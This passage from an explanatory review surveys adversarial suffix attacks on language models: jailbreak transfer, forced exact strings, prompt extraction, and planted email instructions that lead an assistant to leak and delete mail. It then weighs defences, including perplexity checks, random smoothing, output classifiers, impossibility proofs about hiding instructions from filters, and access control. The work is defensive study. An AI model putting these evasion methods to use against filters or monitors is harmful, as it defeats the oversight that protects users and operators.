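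Trying both positions greatly increased transfer between some pairs of models. Suffixes from LLaMA-2 succeeded on Vicuna for 24 per cent of requests when Eddoubi and colleagues tried them only at the end, and for 73 per cent when they also tried them at the beginning. A safety test that tries suffixes only in the position used during the search can therefore greatly underestimate transfer.

### What could explain the difference

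Shared training data could explain why suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and in image recognition, attacks transfer better between a model and one trained to imitate it than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues propose this explanation and suggest testing it with imitations of other closed models. They also report that suffixes optimized on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average transfer of the settings they compared. But that average covers several closed models, so it doesn't show whether the suffixes worked especially well on Claude.

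The type of alignment training could explain why some open models resist adversarial suffixes. Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Starling had preference training, while Vicuna and several other vulnerable models only learned to imitate good answers. Meade and colleagues tested this by training the base version of LLaMA-2-7B on answers from LLaMA-2-7b-chat. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 0.2 per cent of plain requests across five benchmarks, compared with none for the original chat model. Yet GCG jailbroke it within a few steps and far more often than the original, so learning to refuse plain requests evidently doesn't make a model equally resistant to optimized suffixes.

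Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes still transferred to GPT-3.5, which had it too. Starting from the same weights isn't enough for transfer. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked on an original model never worked on a copy fine-tuned to resist suffix searches. Ordinary fine-tuning might have a smaller effect, because it isn't designed to defeat these attacks.

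Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined models' activations to explain why some suffixes work on requests they weren't made for. They made 10,000 jailbreak suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. They also computed each model's refusal direction, which is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones. A suffix that pushed the activations further away from refusal was more likely to work on other requests. Each additional standard deviation of this push multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity between the original and new requests predicted success only very weakly.

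Rewarding the push during the search raised success on Llama-3.2-1B from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. The gain is small, but it suggests that the push probably contributes to success as well as predicting it. Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than suffixes from Qwen2.5-3B did on Llama-3.2-1B. That fits the table above, where suffixes from LLaMA-2, which resisted suffixes from all the other models, usually transferred best. A suffix strong enough to overcome a resistant model's refusals may be more than strong enough to overcome a weaker model's.

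### Exact strings are much less likely to transfer

Making a model less likely to refuse raises the probability of many harmful answers without selecting one wording. This effect can transfer a jailbreak to a new model, but not a forced string, because every token of the string must match. Suppose that each token of a 16-token target still ranks first on the new model with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The probability that all 16 rank first is then only 0.3 per cent.

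*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* measured transfer between models directly. The researchers used GCG to search for prompts that would force one model to output the harmful sentences in AdvBench, then tried those prompts on another model. The success rate was 0.000 for all four pairs: Vicuna-7B to Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-13B to Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-7B to Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B to Gemma-2-2B. A search that could test its candidates on Vicuna-7B itself forced 79 per cent of the sentences from that model. AutoDAN, a successful jailbreak method, also had direct access to the model but forced at most 1 of 574 sentences.

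In tests on web agents, triggers that forced commands from Llama-3.1 also failed on LLaMA-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B. Johnson and colleagues suggest optimizing on several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did. That method helps with jailbreaks, but no published study appears to have optimized gibberish for an exact string on several models and then tested it on a new one. The zeros therefore apply to prompts made for a single model.

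Exact strings can transfer when the prompt is readable or the text is already in the context. The readable prompts from Li and colleagues' investigator, many of which asked for a copy of the target, usually still worked on a larger Llama model. Hui and colleagues optimized four copying queries on LLaMA-2 and sent them to 50 applications on the chatbot platform Poe without knowing the underlying models. The queries recovered 68 per cent of the system prompts exactly, compared with 18 per cent for jailbreak methods adapted to the task. Some of the applications may have used LLaMA-2 or a close relative, but a prompt only has to trigger copying in a new model, which can already reproduce text from its context.

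### Models whose weights are not public

Keeping the weights secret gives much better protection against forced strings than against jailbreaks. An attacker with access only to open models has some chance of finding a jailbreak that transfers to a closed one, and can improve the odds by trying several suffixes in several positions. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports suffixes from open models that worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. To get an arbitrary string, the same attacker would do better to ask the model for a copy in some disguised form than to rely on a gibberish suffix transferring.

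The protection is weaker if the service reveals token probabilities. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* used them to make a version of GPT-3.5 output most of the paper's target sentences. A company that runs an open-weight model unchanged has no such protection.

The closed models in these experiments are several generations old. Their developers may have trained later models on published suffixes or added input checks, so the old transfer rates are a poor guide to how often an attack would work on a leading model of 2026.

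## What input checks and output filters can stop

An input check is a separate program that examines the prompt before the model processes it, and an output filter is a separate program that examines the answer before anyone receives it. Neither changes the model's weights, so a company can add both to a model it didn't train.

### When a filter's mistakes matter

Let R be the set of reachable outputs and E the set of harmful outputs that the filter wrongly accepts. A harmful text gets through only if it belongs to both sets, because some prompt has to produce it and the filter has to miss it. The system is therefore safe exactly when the two sets have nothing in common:

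E ∩ R = ∅

If a model could write only a few harmful texts, a mediocre filter might be enough. Suppose there are 10¹² harmful texts of some kind and the filter misses one in a million, so that E, the set of harmful texts it misses, has a million members. If training left only one in a billion of the harmful texts reachable, and the filter's misses were independent of which texts were reachable, the expected number of reachable texts in E would be 0.001. If all the harmful texts are reachable, that number is a million.

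Because models can copy text from their prompts, nearly every string of moderate length probably has a prompt that produces it. E may contain only strings that no prompt produces, so it probably has to be nearly empty. Training still makes harmful answers rare for ordinary users, but it doesn't make up for the filter's mistakes when somebody is searching for a prompt that produces a harmful string.

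This condition is stricter than many systems need, because an attacker has to find a prompt, not just know that one exists. For a particular attacker, we can replace R with F, the set of outputs that the attacker can force with the available methods and computing power. In the tests by Cherepanova and Zou, GCG forced hardly any random-token strings, so for that method F was far smaller than R is likely to be. But F grows as optimizers improve, so a system that is safe only because F is small can become unsafe even if nobody changes the model or the filter.

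### A secret key and a piece of advice

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic filtering, which looks for a pattern in the text, from semantic filtering, which judges what the text means. Syntactic filtering is well suited to protecting a secret key. For a key of 32 hexadecimal digits, the filter compares every run of 32 characters in the answer with the key and blocks the answer if one matches. It does this whether gibberish, a polite request or an accident led the model to write the key, so the string may be reachable but is never in E.

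Such a filter also almost never raises a false alarm. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so the chance that any of a billion answers, each with 4,000 random characters, would contain the filtered key is about 10⁻²⁶.

The same harmful advice can be worded in many ways. If a paragraph has 40 places where the writer could choose among three expressions, it has 3⁴⁰ versions, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. That is too many to list, so the filter has to recognise the meaning, and it will get some cases wrong.

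Exact matching blocks only specific strings. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a text can pass every pattern test and still carry forbidden content in another form. A stricter filter accepts only outputs from a list approved in advance. If the approval was sound, E is empty, but in the extreme case the model becomes a large lookup table.

A very crude filter is enough to stop some attacks. Geiping and colleagues report that, with greedy decoding, the suffix that made LLaMA-2 repeat "Hello There" and then ramble produced answers averaging 14,613 tokens. Without the attack, the longest of 50 answers had 178 tokens. They remark that the software should have limited response length more strictly, which would have worked against any prompt with this effect.

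### Why force a string you already know?

An attacker who forces an exact string must already know it, because the attacker has to write it into the loss. Making a model print a dangerous recipe this way teaches the attacker nothing. This objection is correct, though limited. Even a proof that a model can be made to output every recipe would not show that it reveals recipes to people who don't already know them. Glukhov and colleagues concede a similar point about users who assemble a forbidden text from permitted pieces. If the pieces are single letters, only someone who knows the text can put them in order.

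The objection doesn't apply to jailbreaks or to suffixes that make the model repeat its hidden system prompt, because there the model supplies text that the attacker doesn't have. An exact string that the attacker already knows can also still harm someone else.

One possible victim is the person who reads the answer. For example, a user might ask for a translation of meaningless Chinese text and receive an attacker's link. Geiping and colleagues note that people may trust the output of popular chat systems.

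The risk is larger when the model is connected to other software. An attacker who knows exactly which command to run but lacks permission could make an AI assistant that has permission run it. Geiping and colleagues describe an assistant that reads and answers email. A malicious email could make it copy the whole inbox into a reply to the sender and then delete the evidence. They consider the possible harm even greater when a language model controls a physical robot.

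A forced string can also serve as false evidence of what a model says. Someone could make a chatbot write a threat or a libel and publish a screenshot of the answer without the prompt. In the car dealer example, the model's answers were legally binding for the company according to the system prompt, so a customer could try to hold the dealer to the forced refund promise. A log that includes the gibberish suffix would expose the trick.

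In most of these cases the text is not harmful in itself. A refund promise, for example, is a good answer from a dealer who gives refunds, so a filter that looks only for dangerous topics would let it through.

### Checks on the prompt

Gibberish suffixes are easy to recognise because language models find them very hard to predict. A perplexity check runs a language model over the prompt and computes the average

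−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

which is the logarithm of the perplexity. It flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. A windowed version does this separately for short stretches of text. If 180 ordinary tokens average 3 and 20 gibberish tokens average 10, the whole prompt averages only 3.7, but a ten-token window inside the gibberish still gives 10.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a simple perplexity check and a windowed one on 20-token GCG suffixes made for jailbreaks. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without a suffix. On five open models, at most 1 per cent of the attack prompts passed the simple check, and none passed the windowed one.

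The windowed check also flagged an average of 9 per cent of ordinary instructions. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the check raises almost 900 false alarms for every attack it catches. Jain and colleagues call the filter heavy-handed and say that losing one ordinary request in ten would be intolerable. They suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead of rejecting them.

Better calibration seems to reduce false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. It resolved the false alarms and caught most of the attacks in their test set. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared real chat messages with 128 "fingerprints", prompts that help a developer recognise a model by its answers. A GCG-based search had found these prompts, so they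 resemble adversarial suffixes. Perplexity under a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, separated the two groups almost perfectly. Jain and colleagues probably had more false alarms because they based their threshold on a narrow set of short requests.

A measure as simple as perplexity works well because every sequence of n tokens drawn uniformly at random has the same probability, |V|⁻ⁿ. For texts of a given length, the ratio between a text's probability under the language model and its probability as random tokens therefore depends only on the language model's probability, which perplexity measures. The fingerprint paper notes that no other statistic distinguishes the two sources better. However, real suffixes are not quite random, and people don't write exactly as a small model predicts.

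*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studied hostile instructions planted in material that Google's models read. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced gibberish but poorly against one that wrote normal language. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also cause false alarms, according to the paper, because they naturally have high perplexity. The check can require almost no extra computation, since a model computes token probabilities anyway.

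#### Changing the prompt at random

Other checks alter the prompt, because optimized gibberish usually stops working after small changes. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes N copies of each prompt, changes a random q per cent of the characters in each copy and runs the model on all of them. A judge program sorts the answers by whether they comply with a harmful request, and the system returns one from the larger group.

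Suppose each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the others, and a tie counts as a successful defence. The vote then succeeds with probability

Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, α = 0.8 gives 99.4 per cent, but α = 0.3 gives only 15 per cent. Voting helps if the random changes already defeat the attack more often than not, and hurts if they are much too weak.

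To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. Their prompts for LLaMA-2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10 per cent of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, so under this assumption the defence works well when k is 5 and less well when it is 12. Real suffixes have no such sharp limit, and the researchers call the assumption a simplification.

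In experiments without a defence, GCG jailbroke Vicuna in 98 per cent of cases and LLaMA-2 in 51 per cent. A defence that randomly swaps characters in copies of the prompt cut both rates to below 1 per cent when it used more than six copies and enough swaps. With only two copies, the rates were 13.9 per cent for Vicuna and 3.1 per cent for LLaMA-2. A version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better than the original.

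The system has to run the model N times for every message, and the added typing errors make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, LLaMA-2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this kind of trade-off unfavourable and proposes changing the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning.

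Robey and colleagues tested their defense only on jailbreaks. Their judge would probably not flag an output of nineteen digits, so the vote that relies on its verdicts would not work without changes. The random changes to the prompt should still stop most gibberish suffixes from forcing an exact string, because a single wrong token in the output makes the attack fail.

#### Rewriting it

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. ChatGPT usually kept the request and dropped the suffix. On Vicuna-7B, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 79 to 5 per cent, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Alpaca-7B it fell only from 96 to 88 per cent, because that model had never learned to refuse most harmful requests and complied with 95 per cent of them even without a suffix.

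Paraphrasing prompts with ChatGPT lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 15 per cent. Sometimes ChatGPT answered the request instead of rephrasing it, and the target model then replied to that answer. Paraphrasing is also unsuitable for tasks that depend on the exact text, such as proofreading a contract or correcting a program.

A milder method splits some tokens into smaller ones without changing the characters, so "studying" may become "study" and "ing". This reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79 to 52 per cent. But it also made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix, perhaps because its refusal training used normal tokens.

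The table compares the checks on Vicuna-7B. The first four rows come from Jain and colleagues and the last two from Robey and colleagues, whose attack was stronger before any defense was applied.

| Check | Attacks that succeed or pass, before | After | Cost for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 79% | 0% | 11% of prompts flagged |
| Windowed perplexity | 79% | 0% | 15% of prompts flagged |
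| Paraphrase | 79% | 5% | Answer quality about 10% lower |
| Splitting tokens | 79% | 52% | Win rate against a reference model falls from 54% to 48% |
| Random changes, 2 copies | 98% | 14% | Two runs per message, some loss of accuracy |
| Random changes, more than 6 copies | 98% | Below 1% | Seven or more runs, some loss of accuracy |

The first results for a new defence tend to be too favourable. Many published defences have proved less effective under adaptive testing, in which researchers design attacks against the specific defence.

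Input checks make gibberish much less useful but don't make R much smaller. A readable request to copy a text has low perplexity and usually survives a few typing errors. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an automated method that writes readable jailbreaks. Random changes cut PAIR's success by 60 per cent across four models, and a perplexity filter cut it by 32 per cent. Both defences nearly eliminated GCG's success. Input checks therefore make one search method harder to use, but an output filter still has to handle the strings that readable prompts produce.

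### What the theory rules out

Several proofs show that no filter can work perfectly in general. Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that has to recognise malicious code from its behaviour will therefore make mistakes.

Rice's theorem rules out a filter that accepts every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. It also allows a cautious filter that rejects every program it can't verify. Such a filter never accepts a harmful program, but it rejects many harmless ones.

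Their second result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user specifies, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient can decode it. For any harmless sentence and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden sentence into the harmless one. The filter can't detect whether the user has that code, so it would have to forbid the harmless sentence too. The same argument applies to every sentence, so the only consistent policies are to forbid everything or to allow everything.

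The conclusion depends on a very strict definition of safety that forbids even a remark about the weather because it might be a coded recipe. It also relies on a code chosen to fit one particular pair of sentences, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually don't know in advance what the model will write or what the filter permits. The proof applies only to filters that examine the output alone. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the instructions for the code there, and Glukhov and colleagues state that this theorem doesn't cover such filters.

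#### Hiding instructions with cryptography

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove limits on both input checks and output filters. Their first theorem is that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no input check running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

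In the proof, an attacker hides an instruction in the wording of an ordinary prompt. A program that generates text makes random choices, for example between two words that fit equally well. The attacker replaces the random numbers that decide those choices with an encrypted instruction, which looks just as random, so the prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the wording, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

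What keeps the check from doing the same is a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The solution serves as the key to the instruction. In the version used here, the solver has to compute

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The only known way without the primes is to square t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. For n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Dividing it by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and a large t, the attacker needs little time, the model has enough, and a faster check runs out.

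The fourth theorem in the paper concerns output filters, including ones that also read the prompt and run for longer than the model. According to the theorem, for every model M there is a similar model M′ and a standard of harm by which the outputs of M′ are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M. The standard is an "oracle", a judgment that neither the filter nor the model can consult. In the proof, applying the standard amounts to solving a puzzle hidden in the answer, which would take any efficient filter too long.

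The oracle represents consequences that become clear only when somebody acts on an output. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. But if a reader can understand and use ordinary harmful instructions, a filter with similar abilities should be able to recognise them. Ball and colleagues also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine, as it is with a listed key.

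Both theorems show that models exist for which filtering fails. They don't show that any model in use is one of them, or how often a filter makes mistakes on models in use. The model in the first theorem has to recover random numbers from the wording of its prompt and solve a puzzle before it answers. Ball and colleagues call this contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The theorems matter most for a model from an untrusted developer, who could build in such behaviour on purpose. Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with the attacker in this way, and hold even against much slower and more powerful checks.

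The results apply to filters that have no access to the model's internal activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone can't ensure safety, but they don't prove that access to the internals would be enough.

### Classifiers in use

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of two filters that judge the meaning of text. Both are language models trained on synthetic examples, and a written "constitution" sets out which categories of content are harmful and which are acceptable. One classifier reads the prompt, while the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The paper reports that this output classifier mitigates GCG, among other attacks. This is presumably because the answer to a gibberish prompt is in plain language, and the output classifier reads only the answer, not the suffix.

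Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cite reports that the original Constitutional Classifiers system required 23 per cent more computation and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. They compare their own version of that system with three newer designs. All four target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computation, older design = 100 | Serious flaws per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
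|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The second design evaluates each part of the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. This takes more computation, since a larger model has to process everything. The third design saves computation by sending only about 10 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier.

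The last design starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already computes. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, compared with roughly one in eleven for the windowed perplexity check.

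Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the last design by finding a single strategy that would work on all eight forbidden questions. A flaw counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. In about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious flaw, after 30 hours of work, and no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

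One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely. At the older design's rate, we would expect testers to find three or four in that many attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. The three newer designs together had eight serious flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate, though the rewards and questions also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found strategies that worked on every question against the third design.

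These figures show that a filter for meaning can use little compute and cause few false alarms while making attacks much harder to find. They don't show that E is empty, and they concern one narrow subject. A classifier trained to recognise weapons information would not be expected to block a forced refund, a planted link or a command that closes a browser tab. The tests also measured jailbreaks by people, not how often an optimizer could force an exact string past the system.

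### Treating the output as untrusted

Geiping and colleagues conclude that any output a language model generates from user input must be considered insecure, and that there may be no fundamental fix. In the setting they describe, user input has to include emails, web pages and anything else a stranger could have written.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend access control, the long-established practice of deciding who may do what, and propose separating trusted from untrusted users and inputs. Applied to software that acts on a model's output, this means giving the output no more authority than the least trusted source of the model's input. Once the email assistant has read a message from a stranger, the program around it could let the model draft a reply but not forward other messages or delete anything. The program can enforce these limits even if the stranger fully controls what the model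 writes.

The car dealer's chatbot could work in a similar way. The model would fill in a refund request, but an ordinary program would check the order against the company's rules and decide whether to pay. No suffix can change that decision, because the program doesn't take its rules from the model's text. If the company has declared the chatbot's answers binding, it would also have to stop doing that, because a suffix could still force a written promise.

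When a model chooses an action, the software can offer it a short list of permitted commands and reject everything else. This kind of approved-list filter is far more practical for commands than for conversation. It stops an attacker from issuing a command that isn't on the list, but not from forcing a permitted one at the wrong moment. A command to send money or delete files therefore needs a further check, outside the model, on the amount, the recipient or the user's consent.

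These restrictions also limit what the assistant can do for its owner. An assistant that may never forward a message after reading a stranger's email can't forward that email to a colleague when its owner asks. The program can ask the owner to confirm, as long as it shows the actual recipient and content rather than the model's description of them.
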